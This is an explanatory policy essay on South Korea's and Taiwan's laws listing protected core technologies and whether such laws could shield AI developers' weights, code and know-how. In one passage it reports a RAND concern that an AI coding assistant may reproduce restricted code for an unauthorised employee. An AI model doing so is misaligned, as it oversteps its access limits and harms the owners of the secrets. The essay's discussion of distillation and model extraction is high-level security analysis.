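# South Korea's and Taiwan's Core Technology Protection Laws as Models for Protecting AI Developers

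## Trade secrets, state lists of protected technology, and what AI developers have to lose

South Korea and Taiwan each keep an official list of technologies whose theft carries heavier punishment than the theft of an ordinary trade secret. South Korea lists "national core technologies" under the Industrial Technology Protection Act, a law passed in 2006. Taiwan lists "national core key technologies", and since 2022 its National Security Act has treated economic espionage on them as a national security crime. Most prosecutions so far concern semiconductors.

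Companies that build advanced AI models have a similar problem. Their most valuable assets are secrets, many employees know parts of them, and competitors abroad want them. A government that wants to protect these companies might well copy South Korea's or Taiwan's law, so how well those laws have worked matters.

Both laws build on the idea of a trade secret, which is information that is not public, has economic value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Article 2 of Taiwan's *Trade Secrets Act* (2020) sets these three conditions, and according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the great majority of countries apply the same ones. A recipe, a manufacturing process or a piece of source code can qualify. So can a record of failed experiments, since a rival who reads it can avoid repeating them. Protection requires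 no registration and applies for as long as the information meets the conditions.

This informality leaves the owner to detect and prove misuse. If an engineer leaves with a confidential process and a rival starts to use it, the former employer has to notice, then prove that the process met all three conditions and that the rival obtained it improperly, although the rival holds most of the evidence. The employer has to act quickly, because a secret loses its protection once it becomes generally known, and the lawsuit may itself expose the information unless the judge closes the hearing or restricts access to the file. The law also covers only dishonest conduct. As WIPO explains, a competitor may discover the same thing independently or, in general, work it out by taking a product apart, and a former employee may keep using the general knowledge, skill and experience gained in the old job.

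Criminal law helps somewhat. In Taiwan, the basic trade secret offence carries up to five years in prison, but prosecutors can bring the charge only after a complaint, so a company that wants to keep a theft quiet can prevent a prosecution by not filing one. The aggravated offence, which applies when the thief intends to use the secret abroad, carries one to ten years and needs no complaint.

### What an official list changes

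Designation, the official act of placing a technology on the list, gives the state its own interest in the secret and gives the owner duties. CSET's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), an English version of the law from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out South Korea's duties. As the law stood in early 2023, a company, university or institute with a national core technology had to set up protection zones, control entry or inspect belongings at the door, sign confidentiality agreements and manage the turnover of specialists who handled the technology. Nobody could refuse these measures without a justifiable reason.

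The holder also loses some freedom to sell the technology abroad. If the state subsidised the research, the holder needs the industry minister's approval before transferring the technology abroad. Otherwise it must report the transfer in advance, and the minister can block it if it is likely to have a material impact on national security. Amendments in 2011 extended these kinds of controls to foreign mergers and acquisitions, as Park and Lee explain in *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. The minister can also ask an intelligence agency to investigate exports made without approval, and an intelligence agency nominates a member of the committee that reviews designations.

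Article 8 of Taiwan's National Security Act, *國家安全法* (2022), sets a prison term of five to twelve years for taking the trade secrets of a listed technology on behalf of a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force. The five-year minimum equals the maximum for basic trade secret theft. In the same session, legislators barred employees in key industries from travelling to China without permission (Taipei Times, 2022).

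Liu Yi-chun, a Taiwanese prosecutor, complained in the Taipei Times (2023) that Taiwan's offence requires both a trade secret and a listed technology, which makes convictions harder to win. Liu preferred the South Korean approach, where unauthorised access to a protected technology and its transfer are crimes in themselves. The difference could matter a good deal to an AI developer, because under Taiwan's rule a laboratory with lax internal security might fail the "reasonable measures" condition and lose both the stronger protection and ordinary trade secret protection.

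Such lists differ from three older instruments that are easily confused with them. A patent works in nearly the opposite way. The inventor publishes the invention and in return can, for a limited time, stop others from using it, including a rival who developed it independently. Patents suit products that competitors could take apart anyway, but they suit factory processes much less well, because publication reveals the process to everyone and the patent holder may never learn who is using it.

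Export controls govern what owners may send abroad, but people who steal technology bypass the licensing process. South Korea already controlled exports of defence materials and strategic items when it passed the 2006 law. It added the law because illegal leaks of industrial technology had become serious in the 2000s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *How to Prevent Technology Leakage Through 'Legitimate Transactions'*. In Taiwan, the Foreign Trade Act oversees strategic "commodities" while the core list protects technologies, according to Mi-yong Kim, a former US export control official whose remarks Focus Taiwan reported. The two systems overlap somewhat in South Korea, where approval to export a national core technology can also serve as a permit under its own Foreign Trade Act.

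Classic espionage law protects the state's own secrets. Taiwan's *Classified National Security Information Protection Act* defines classified information as information that the government owns or controls, which leaves out a private company's chip recipe. South Korea's law had a further gap. Article 98 of its Criminal Act punished spying for an "enemy", which legally meant only North Korea. Ben Forney, a doctoral researcher in Seoul, explains in *Changing South Korea's Espionage Law is Good for Business* that this left out cases involving China, which was implicated in most of the industrial leaks. A new Article 98-2, in force since 13 September 2026, also covers other foreign states, but it still concerns state secrets.

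### Why two chip economies wrote lists

South Korea and Taiwan both depend heavily on a narrow range of manufacturing skills. South Korea's strength is memory chips, which store data. Semiconductors made up $62.98 billion of the country's $121.64 billion in exports in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026), and exports amount to about half of the economy. The AI boom has inflated chips' share of exports, with chip exports more than tripling in a year, but the country already depended on them before the boom. The Bank of Korea now worries about how few countries and companies the trade relies on, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

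Taiwan's strength is contract chipmaking, the manufacture of chips that other companies design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) alone held a record 72.5% of the world market among specialist contract chipmakers in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). A leak from a company that dominant is almost by definition a national matter. The law firm Lee and Li describes the 2022 amendments as an effort to keep Taiwan's high-tech industries competitive and stop core technologies from flowing out.

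Engineers hold much of the skill that both countries want to keep, and Chinese chipmakers have been hiring them. In *Taiwan's Enhanced Trade Secret Restrictions and Stricter Penalties* (2023), Po-Chien Chen, a partner at the law firm Jones Day, says Taiwan passed its new law because more and more cases involved a Chinese competitor attracting Taiwanese engineers who were already working in China. In South Korea, Forney writes, former employees with decades of specialised knowledge were the culprits in more than half of industrial espionage cases, after foreign firms made them lucrative offers. Some companies began giving retirees ceremonial posts to keep them from leaving.

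The losses are harder to measure. Forney cites the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's spy agency, which counted 552 leaks to foreign countries between 2003 and 2023 and put losses since 2018 at more than 25 trillion won. The loss figure is an estimate from an agency whose job is to stop such leaks, so it should probably carry less weight than the count. Police recorded 589 thefts of industrial technology and trade secrets over five years, and 517 of them involved only domestic parties. A law aimed at foreign leaks therefore addresses a minority of cases, though they are the ones a government fears most.

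Taiwan's lawmakers also heard an early objection that applies fairly strongly to AI. The Taipei Times (2021) warned that it would be hard to define which core technologies deserved the same protection as national security secrets, and to balance that protection against firms' freedom to do business.

### What an AI developer holds, and how it gets out

An AI developer's secrets include model weights, training code, research know-how, data, and the designs of its chips and computing clusters. These leak in different ways, so a law that protects one may do little for another.

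Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model, given suitable computers, without repeating any of the research. The obvious danger is that an intruder or an insider copies the file. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or supplier with authorised access to the secret. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of work that its chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND, counts 38 distinct routes of attack. But a company can at least restrict access to a file. Even the second of RAND's five security levels for weights requires companies to keep them on servers rather than laptops.

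A rival can also obtain some of a model's ability without touching the file. In distillation, one developer sends many questions to another's model and trains its own model on the answers. A related technique, model extraction, uses the answers to infer facts about the model's internals, and researchers have used it to recover one component of OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. Neither method needs an insider, and both resemble taking a product apart, which trade secret law generally allows unless a contract forbids it. It is therefore doubtful that a law about stolen secrets could do much to prevent them.

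Training code is easier to steal than weights in one respect, because it has to be kept where people work on it. Copies are on researchers' machines and in shared repositories, notebooks and abandoned experiments. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe a newer risk. An AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reproduce restricted code for an employee who is not authorized to see it.

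Research know-how is the hardest to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight can be a long training procedure or a trick that takes two sentences to explain. Participants in their study thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Researchers who change jobs take such ideas with them without copying anything, and may not realise that the ideas belong to their former employer.

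WIPO accepts that information in someone's memory can be a trade secret, but also that people may use their general skill and experience in a new job. Knowing that a certain way of preparing data does not work could count as either a trade secret or general experience. A court would have to decide which it is for each person, and a state list would need entries precise enough for researchers to know in advance whether their knowledge is covered.

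The evidence on these routes is expert judgement. In the RAND study, which identified 44 routes of attack, twenty specialists rated how feasible each was for attackers of different strength. They were most concerned about human contact, including recruitment and careless talk, and judged the risk from former employees to be real even with the weakest class of attacker. These judgements are weak evidence of how often such leaks happen, but they match the South Korean pattern, in which the usual suspect is a departing employee.

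Other companies also handle an AI developer's training data and hardware designs, so an insider who leaks them may never have worked for the developer. A training dataset can leak as a copied file, either from the developer or from a supplier that collects, labels or stores part of it. A company that designs its own AI chips has to show the design to a manufacturer, and equipment vendors and builders see the plans for a computing cluster.

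A thief's gain also depends on what is stolen. Stolen weights are useful at once, but newer models soon overtake them. Know-how can improve every later model if the thief has the computers and staff to apply it. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A well-equipped rival could therefore save a great deal of time by learning a few such methods early.

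Whether a list like South Korea's or Taiwan's would help depends on three questions. The first is whether the law deters theft. The sentences thieves receive and any change in foreign recruiters' methods would be better evidence of this than the number of cases. Case counts can't settle the question because a rise can mean more theft or better policing. In South Korea, for example, arrests and convictions rose after a special police crackdown in 2022.

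Convicting someone for leaking technology doesn't take the knowledge away from the rival who received it. Forney observes that South Korean trials often take years, by which time the stolen technology is no longer cutting-edge. This delay could be a bigger problem in AI, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks.

Security measures can also burden staff. South Korea's statute requires institutions to try to protect researchers from unfair treatment, yet unions there have objected that a Samsung Display system meant to stop people from filming screens during remote work invades employees' privacy. For AI laboratories facing the most capable foreign intelligence services, the RAND benchmarks include travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. The experts in that study mostly agreed that such measures would be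 very costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it.

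## South Korea lists its national core technologies, 2006 to 2024

The Industrial Technology Protection Act dates from 27 October 2006, when illegal leaks of technology abroad had become a serious problem. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2023) lists thirteen amending acts between 2008 and January 2023. Parliament did not add the heaviest penalty until 2019.

The Act protects a wide class of "industrial technology" and, within it, the much smaller group of national core technologies. Industrial technology is technology that a government body has designated, announced or certified under one of several statutes. It includes new construction methods, health technologies, and casting and welding techniques. A national core technology must also be one whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security and the economy, because it is very valuable or its industry could grow a great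 deal.

The wide class led to a legal defeat in July 2013, when the Constitutional Court struck down part of the original penalty clause as too unclear, according to Shin & Kim's *Key provision of Korean Industrial Technology Protection Act Declared Unconstitutional*. The court relied on the principle that nobody may be punished unless the law clearly defines the crime. Article 2 of the Act, which parliament amended in 2011 and again in 2015, now names the relevant statutes and also covers any other technology that the industry minister declares in the official gazette. Since 2015 companies have been able to ask the ministry whether their technology counts. Any country that attaches prison terms to a list of technologies would face the same demand for clarity, which could be hard to meet for something as loosely bounded as AI research know-how.

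### How a technology gets onto the list

Only ministers can propose a technology. Under Article 9, the industry minister selects a candidate, or another minister selects one from their own field and notifies the industry minister. If the industry minister's candidate belongs to another ministry's field, the two ministries consult first. Specialist committees for each field review the candidates, and then the Industrial Technology Protection Committee deliberates. The industry minister chairs this committee, which has up to 25 members. The minister then designates the technology and publishes the designation in a notice.

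The ministers must limit their selection to "the minimum extent necessary". They consider the technology's effect on national security and the economy, the market share of the products that use it, the state of research in the field, and the need to let technology spread. The last factor weighs against listing, since a listed technology is harder to license, sell or study jointly with foreigners. A company that holds the technology can ask the committee to hear its views. The same steps apply to changing or removing an entry.

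Designating the metals company Korea Zinc's zinc smelting process as a national core technology took between nine and fifteen months. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Korea Zinc's Zinc Smelting Technology to Be Newly Designated*, the proposal began with suggestions from ministries and industry in the second half of 2024, which expert committees and then the main committee reviewed. On 6 May 2025 the ministry published a draft notice and invited comments until 27 May. The draft then went through regulatory review, and ZDNet Korea reported the final notice on 1 October 2025.

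The ministry's reasons differed for each of the three technologies in that draft. It wanted to list the zinc process, which removes impurities from zinc concentrate, for its economic and environmental merits and to reduce South Korea's dependence on foreign sources. It wanted to list the manufacture of multilayer ceramic capacitors, tiny components that store charge in electronic circuits, to keep a technical lead and prevent leaks. The third technology, a radar payload, matters for defence. "National security" therefore has a fairly broad meaning on this list, and a government could add AI technologies on economic grounds without broadening that meaning.

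Speed would be a bigger problem, because a useful training method might well become common knowledge before a process this long had finished. The South Korean government seems to accept that designation can come too late even for manufacturing. In October 2026 it promised to list technologies in good time (Joo, 2026, *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대*, ZDNet Korea).

### Narrow products, broad activities

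Each entry is a short technical phrase, often with a number in it. Samsung's web page *Security* gives English versions of the ten semiconductor entries. The first covers the design, processing, devices and 3D stacking of "DRAM of 30 nm class or lower". DRAM is the fast memory a computer uses while running, and the number of nanometres is a rough measure of how small the circuits are. The second covers the same areas for "NAND flash with 64 layers or more". NAND flash is memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and manufacturers fit more data on a chip by stacking more layers.

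Each entry covers only products that meet a technical threshold, which a chip engineer can check. A process for an older flash chip with 48 layers, for example, falls outside the 64-layer entry. But for the products it covers, each entry includes nearly all of a manufacturer's know-how, from design to processing. The DRAM entry has also come to cover more over time. Every modern generation of DRAM is below 30 nanometres, so an entry that once covered only the most advanced chips now covers a memory maker's ordinary business.

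Industry had complained for some time that the names of listed technologies were unclear, and in July 2024 the ministry reworded 24 of them. The law firm Lee & Ko compares the old and new versions in a note for the legal directory asialaw. The revision added the 64-layer threshold to the flash entry, which had covered any multi-layer 3D flash. The ministry also raised the minimum strength for steel reinforcing bars from 600 to 700 megapascals and limited the excavator entry to machines of 20 tons or more. It broadened some other entries, such as the one for high-nickel battery cathodes, which now includes the precursor material.

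The revised entry for self-driving cars is perhaps the most useful model for a fast-moving field. It covers cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and precise positioning, but only systems that have been on the market for less than three years. A technology therefore leaves the list without a committee having to remove it. This limit suits AI methods better than a fixed threshold, although a developer would have to work out when a method it uses only internally first reached "the market".

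Companies don't always get the entries they want. The Elec, a South Korean electronics news site, described an earlier attempt to add OLED display manufacturing equipment, when the list had only seven semiconductor entries. Samsung Display pushed hard for the addition because it believed its technology for making curved-edge panels had leaked to China. The government also tried to add the word "equipment" to the semiconductor entries, but judged that the revision would be difficult to carry through. Display makers have an interest in such a change, but equipment suppliers would have had to submit their exports for state review.

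### From 69 entries to 79

The list has grown slowly. In January 2021 it went from 69 technologies to 71, in 12 fields, according to Moon's *Addition of National Core Technologies Including Samsung and SK Ultra-Small Image Sensors*. The additions included image sensors of one micrometre or less, advanced chip packaging and the design of 5G systems. The list had 73 entries by May 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily, and 75 in 13 fields by early 2024.

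In February 2024 the committee approved changes to 31 technologies, which The Asia Business Daily's *The 49th Industrial Technology Protection Committee Meeting Held* called a large-scale reorganisation. The notice took effect on 5 July. It added four technologies, including a hydrogen-burning gas turbine and the body design of high-speed trains, and removed three nuclear technologies that had become generally known, which raised the total by one to 76. The three additions proposed in May 2025 brought the list to 79, the figure the government gave in March 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Management of 513 Strategic Technologies*.

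The list grew modestly, by ten entries in about five years, and the government does remove entries. The totals are a poor measure of how much technology the list covers, because a single entry can describe one alloy or most of the memory chip industry.

### What a holder has to do

Article 10 requires security measures inside the company, and guidelines from January 2021 describe them in more detail. Samsung exceeds these requirements, at least on paper, by putting an executive in charge of each listed technology to oversee its security and approve how staff handle it.

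A holder must also immediately report a suspected leak to the industry minister and an intelligence agency. Under ordinary trade secret law, a company can keep a theft quiet to protect its reputation or share price. The reporting duty would matter for AI developers because they might otherwise have good reasons to do the same.

Enforcement of these duties has been weak. Under the law as of 2023, a person who obstructed the security measures or a holder who failed to report a leak faced an administrative fine of at most 10 million won (about $7,000). The minister could survey how well companies protected their technology, but could only recommend improvements. Joo writes that in October 2026 the government proposed a power to order improvements. According to the newspaper Busan Ilbo, on 30 October the ministry set up a temporary team to inspect more institutions and pass signs of illegal conduct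 to investigators. The team will also write guidance on using AI and cloud services.

A holder that received state research funding for its technology needs the minister's approval to export it. Other holders only have to report the export beforehand, and they can ask for an advance review if they are unsure whether it bears on national security.

Funding is a poor guide to danger, because a privately developed process can do just as much harm if a rival obtains it. The state's claim to control something it paid for is easy to understand, but under this rule most of a privately funded AI company's secrets would get the lighter treatment.

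"Export" covers much more than sales. Under the guidelines described by the law firm Shin & Kim, it includes sending data, giving technical guidance, posting staff abroad for long periods and doing joint research that in effect shares the technology. It can also include holding a seminar for a specific institution, giving documents to a foreign regulator or filing evidence in a foreign court. Letting a foreign company view the technology on a cloud service also counts, even if no file leaves the server. An AI developer subject to such a rule would probably need permission, or at least have to file a report, before giving a foreign partner access to listed model weights on a rented machine.

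This wide definition creates a lot of paperwork for routine business. In July 2023 the ministry introduced a yearly review that covers certain low-risk exports together, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Industry Introduces Comprehensive and Rapid Export Review Procedures*. It applies to foreign approval of medicines and to joint research with a company's overseas subsidiaries. The ministry also set up a faster procedure for patent disputes abroad, where a company may have little time to submit evidence.

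**Foreign takeovers.** The same division between approval and reporting applies when a foreigner wants to buy a holder. The reporting duty for technology developed without subsidies began only in August 2019. If the foreign buyer initiates the deal, the holder must tell the minister without delay. The minister can attach conditions to an approval or order the parties to undo a deal.

Buying half or more of a company's shares counts as a takeover. Buying a smaller stake also counts if the buyer becomes the largest shareholder and gains dominant influence over management. So does a loan that lets the lender choose most of the executives. AI companies often raise very large sums from a few investors, so the provisions on smaller stakes and loans would probably matter more to them than the 50% threshold.

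Foreigners could still avoid the review by buying through a South Korean company or organisation, and it did not cover the sale or closure of a holder's overseas subsidiaries. The October 2026 plan would extend the review to both.

### Offences and penalties before July 2025

Article 14 began by making it a crime to obtain industrial technology through theft, deception, threats or other improper means. It also criminalised leaks by anyone with a duty of confidentiality, if they acted for unjust profit or to harm the owner. A person who acquired or used the technology knowing of either offence was guilty too, and gross negligence about where it came from was enough for a lesser charge.

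The law also made it an offence for a departing engineer to keep copies, for unjust profit or to cause harm, after the employer had asked for their return or deletion. It was an offence for a company to export a subsidised core technology without approval or to ignore an order to stop, and for anyone who received technical information through a lawsuit to use it for any other purpose.

According to CSET's English text of the Act, penalties depended on the technology and where it was going. A person who stole or leaked a national core technology for use abroad faced at least three years in prison, with no upper limit, and a fine of up to 1.5 billion won, or about $1 million. For other industrial technology meant for use abroad, the maximum was 15 years in prison or a fine of 1.5 billion won. If the technology stayed in South Korea, the maximum was ten years or a fine of one billion won.

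The penalty for domestic theft was the same whether or not the technology was on the core list. Most of the thefts that South Korean police recorded involved only domestic parties, so the list usually did not affect the sentencing range. The three-year minimum also did not apply to a company that exported its own core technology without the required approval, an offence that came under the 15-year maximum.

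The Act reached beyond the thief in several ways:

- Attempts were punishable, and preparing or conspiring to take technology for use abroad carried up to three years.
- The state confiscated the proceeds, or collected their value if it could not seize them.
- An employer whose staff committed the offence for its business could be fined as well, unless it had supervised them properly.
- In a civil case, a court could award up to three times the loss if the infringement was intentional.

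In many leak cases, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant sought unjust profit or harm and also intended the technology to be used abroad. Amendments in force since July 2025 relaxed both requirements and raised the fines.

### Two more laws for the same secret

The Strategic Industries Act, passed in early 2022 and in force since 4 August 2022, added another list, covering technologies that matter for supply chains, exports and jobs. The Act is partly industrial policy. Companies with listed technologies can get tax reductions and ask the ministry to improve regulations that hold up their research or production. In an emergency, the government can intervene in production and supply for up to six months. Shin & Kim count 17 designations in June 2023 and two more, in robotics and defence, in 2025.

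The security duties resemble those of the older law, with three main differences. Exports and foreign takeovers always need the minister's approval, whoever paid for the research. Officials can enter a company's premises, inspect documents and question staff. The Act also allows restrictions on job changes by specialists a company has designated.

Its penalties are also meant to be stricter. Lee & Ko's note for the legal directory Chambers gives a prison term of "up to 5 years" and a fine of up to 2 billion won. But five years is more likely to be the minimum, because the same note describes the penalties as stricter than those of the Industrial Technology Protection Act, which already had a three-year minimum and a 15-year maximum for leaks abroad.

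The Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act is South Korea's general trade secret law. It does not rely on a list, so it covers secrets unknown to the ministry, but only if the owner has kept them secret. A stolen chip process can fall under all three laws at once. Managing IP's *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea* reports that new guidelines in July 2024 raised the sentences recommended to judges in ordinary trade secret cases.

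| Category | Who designates it | Heaviest punishment before July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial technology | Several government bodies, under different statutes | For use abroad, up to 15 years or a fine of up to 1.5 billion won |
| National core technology | The industry minister, after the Industrial Technology Protection Committee deliberates | For use abroad, at least 3 years, plus a fine of up to 1.5 billion won |
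| Strategic technology | The industry minister, after a separate committee's review | Probably at least 5 years, with a fine of up to 2 billion won |
| Trade secret | Nobody | For use abroad, up to 15 years or a fine of up to 1.5 billion won |

Neither state list contains all of the other, according to Shin & Kim, and a technology can be on both. If it is, approval under the Strategic Industries Act also satisfies the older law, so the company does not have to apply twice. In March 2026 the government counted 513 technologies under four statutes, including 365 that qualify for tax relief, and decided to group them into 19 common fields so companies could find out what applied to them.

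The two protective lists give companies opposite incentives. Strategic status brings money along with the restrictions, while core status brings restrictions without direct support. A company that expects to sell technology or shares abroad may therefore prefer not to find out that it has a core technology.

### Making holders come forward

For years, a company could ask the ministry whether its technology matched an entry on the list, but the ministry could not require it to ask. The duties applied from the day a notice took effect, whether or not the company had asked. But if the company did not apply, the ministry might not know there was anything to inspect, and a prosecutor might have to determine after a leak whether the technology was on the list.

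Parliament closed this gap on 27 December 2024. Under the amendments, which Lee & Ko explain in a second note for Chambers, the ministry can notify a company, university or research institute that it probably holds a core technology. The recipient then has 30 days to apply for an official determination, and can get up to 30 more for a good reason. If the ministry determines that the technology is core, the recipient must register as a holder within another 30 days. The same registration deadline applies to anyone who acquires a core technology from another holder, and to companies whose technology turns out to be on the strategic list.

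The amendments also let the government stop a deal faster. Previously, when a company exported a core technology or sold itself to a foreigner without the required approval or report, the minister had to ask an intelligence agency to investigate and take the result to the committee before issuing an order. Now the minister can order the company to stop or reverse the transaction at once. The longer procedure remains for companies that obtained approval by deception, where there is more to investigate. Ignoring an order over a takeover was already a crime, but the ministry can now also charge up to 10 million won for each day of delay, without waiting for a criminal trial.

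A company that fails to apply or register faces a single penalty of up to 10 million won, which a chip maker could easily pay to stay off the register. Registration probably works better on firms that had never checked their status than on firms that want to hide it. The ministry must suspect that a company holds a listed technology before it can send a notice, and this would be harder with AI. A factory's products give some indication of the processes used to make them, but AI models that seem similar to users may have been trained with quite different methods.

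## Taiwan makes economic espionage a national security crime, 2022

Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act dates from 1996. By the early 2010s companies were complaining that it no longer deterred theft, according to Managing IP's *Taiwan pushes to improve law on trade secrets*, and in 2013 legislators added prison terms. The English text from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs sets out four kinds of criminal conduct:

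- taking a trade secret by theft, fraud, threats, unauthorised copying or other wrongful means, or using or disclosing a secret taken that way
- copying, using or disclosing a secret without the owner's permission
- keeping or hiding a secret after the owner has ordered its deletion
- knowingly acquiring, using or disclosing a secret that someone else has mishandled in one of these ways

The offender must also have sought an illicit gain or meant to harm the owner.

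These penalties carry a minimum of only one year in prison, even when the offender intends to use the secret abroad. Taiwan's Criminal Code lets a court suspend a prison term of two years or less, so a convicted engineer could avoid prison. The Taipei Times reported that during the 2022 debate, the legislator Chiang Yung-chang said prosecutors sometimes deferred prosecution or accepted plea bargains because large companies are difficult to deal with.

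趙 (2022), a legal scholar writing in a Taiwanese military law journal, criticises the Trade Secrets Act for having no national security perspective. The Act treats the theft of a chip process as a loss to its owner, no matter who obtains it.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The best-known case under the old law involved the secrets of Micron, an American company that makes DRAM memory chips and has factories in Taiwan. In 2016 United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, agreed to develop DRAM technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-backed Chinese memory maker. UMC had hired the former head of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, who negotiated the deal, and it also recruited engineers from the subsidiary.

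According to the US Department of Justice, one of these engineers brought along more than 900 Micron files. After UMC's IT staff found Micron material on an employee's computer, an executive approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so that colleagues could keep using the files unnoticed.

Taiwanese prosecutors charged UMC and three employees in 2017. In June 2020 a court in Taichung sentenced the employees to prison terms of 4.5 to 6.5 years and fined UMC NT$100 million. Micron and UMC settled their dispute in November 2021. Two months later the appeal court cut the fine to NT$20 million, about $700,000, and gave two engineers suspended sentences of a year or less. UMC had meanwhile pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $60 million.

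Fujian Jinhua escaped criminal punishment. A US judge acquitted it in February 2024 after finding that prosecutors hadn't proved their case. American export controls hurt it much more than the prosecution did. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying it without a licence, and its plans for mass production soon stalled. A heavier sentence for the engineers would not have stopped Fujian Jinhua from using what it had received.

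Taiwan's legislature passed the new law on 20 May 2022, less than four months after the appeal ruling. Chao Tien-lin, a legislator who supported the law, argued that a country able to protect business secrets should have a place in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a group the United States was then setting up.

### What the amendments punish

Article 3 of the amended National Security Act, *國家安全法*, repeats the four kinds of conduct almost word for word, but it also requires that the secret belong to a national core key technology and that the offender act for a foreign beneficiary. Legislators left out the condition about illicit gain or harm, so prosecutors don't have to prove why the offender did it.

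The only open-ended phrase in the statute is "other improper means", which concerns how someone obtains a secret, although Lee and Li describe the acts covered as open-ended.

The beneficiary can be a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force. It can also be an organisation that one of these has set up or controls in substance, or a person it has sent. "Foreign country" includes friendly ones, so an engineer who passes a listed process to an American or Japanese state body faces the same sentence as one who passes it to a Chinese body. Elsewhere the Act treats China differently, with a sentence of at least seven years in prison for anyone who builds an organisation for China in order to endanger national security, compared with at least three for other countries.

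Private companies are harder to classify. Fujian Jinhua would probably have qualified because of its state backing, but many Chinese technology firms have mixed or unclear ownership, and a prosecutor would have to show that the state controls them in substance. 趙 separately discusses what control "in substance" means.

A separate offence, in the second paragraph of Article 3, covers some of the cases that this definition leaves out. It applies to anyone who commits any of the four acts intending to use the secret in a foreign country, China, Hong Kong or Macau. Prosecutors don't need to identify a beneficiary, so an engineer who takes a listed process to a private foreign start-up, or uses it to found one, could still be guilty.

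### Penalties

The two new offences extend the scale in the Trade Secrets Act.

| Offence | Prison term | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade secret theft | Up to 5 years | NT$1 million to NT$10 million |
| The same, for use abroad | 1 to 10 years | NT$3 million to NT$50 million |
| Theft of a core technology secret for use abroad | 3 to 10 years | NT$5 million to NT$50 million |
| Theft of a core technology secret for a foreign beneficiary | 5 to 12 years | NT$5 million to NT$100 million |

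A judge may add a fine to the prison term but can't impose it instead. The Taipei Times described the two as alternatives, but *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022), by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO, matches the statute. The maximum fine of NT$100 million was about $3.4 million when the law passed, which is little for a large chipmaker. But if the offender gained more than that maximum, the court can raise the fine to between two and ten times the gain. A company that made NT$200 million from a stolen process could be fined up to NT$2 billion. This multiplier already applied to ordinary trade secrets stolen for use abroad. It has no effect if the police catch the thief before anyone profits.

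The higher minimums probably matter more than the two extra years at the top. Taiwan's Code of Criminal Procedure rules out deferred prosecution and plea bargains for crimes with a minimum sentence of three years or more. For individuals, at least, this removes the two options Chiang complained about. The higher minimums also make it much harder for a judge to suspend the sentence. An offender who confesses during the investigation and at every trial can have the sentence reduced, normally by up to half. For economic espionage, that still leaves two and a half years, which is too long to suspend.

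The law offers much more to offenders who cooperate. If a confession leads investigators to accomplices or prevents serious harm to national security, the court must reduce the sentence or waive it. Someone who turns themselves in with the same result is not punished. An employee who regrets helping a foreign recruiter therefore has a strong reason to come forward early. This could also help AI developers, who may not otherwise find out what a departing researcher has passed on, or to whom.

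Attempts are also punishable because, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), the damage from such an act could be extremely serious. Soldiers, civil servants and other public employees sent to prison for either offence lose their pensions and must repay any pension payments they have received since committing it.

If a representative, agent or employee commits either crime in the course of business, the company faces the same fine as the individual unless it shows that it did its utmost to prevent the crime. UMC was fined under the same rule in the Trade Secrets Act. A company that hires from a competitor would want evidence that it checked what its new employees brought with them. UMC would have difficulty explaining its separate laptops under this test.

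### The court and its secrecy rules

The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court hears the first trial for both offences. It also hears related charges that would normally start in the High Court, such as building an organisation for a foreign power. In April 2023 legislators gave the court first trials for ordinary trade secret crimes as well, the Taipei Times reported. It can therefore try a case whether or not the technology turns out to be on the list.

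The Act also allows a court to set up a dedicated tribunal or to name particular judges for these cases. Chiu Hsien-chih, an opposition legislator, objected that this might conflict with the principle that nobody should choose the judge for a particular case. The worry is reasonable because there are so few cases that one or two judges could decide most of them.

Prosecutors can order suspects, victims, lawyers and witnesses to keep secret what they learn during an investigation and to use it only for the investigation. Anyone who breaks such an order faces up to five years in prison, compared with three in an ordinary trade secret case. A company may hesitate to report a theft because the investigation would show its secrets to more people, and the heavier penalty should make reporting a little less risky.

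### A crime without a list

The economic espionage provisions could hardly be used for a year and a half. Article 20 left the starting date to the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. More importantly, Article 3 defines a national core key technology as one that the Executive Yuan has announced, so without a list, no trade secret could meet the definition.

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy, released the first list on 5 December 2023. According to Chung's *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*, the Executive Yuan announced the following week that the provisions had taken effect. The Trade Secrets Act still covers earlier thefts, because new criminal laws don't apply retroactively. A government that copies this design for AI should have its first list ready when the law passes.

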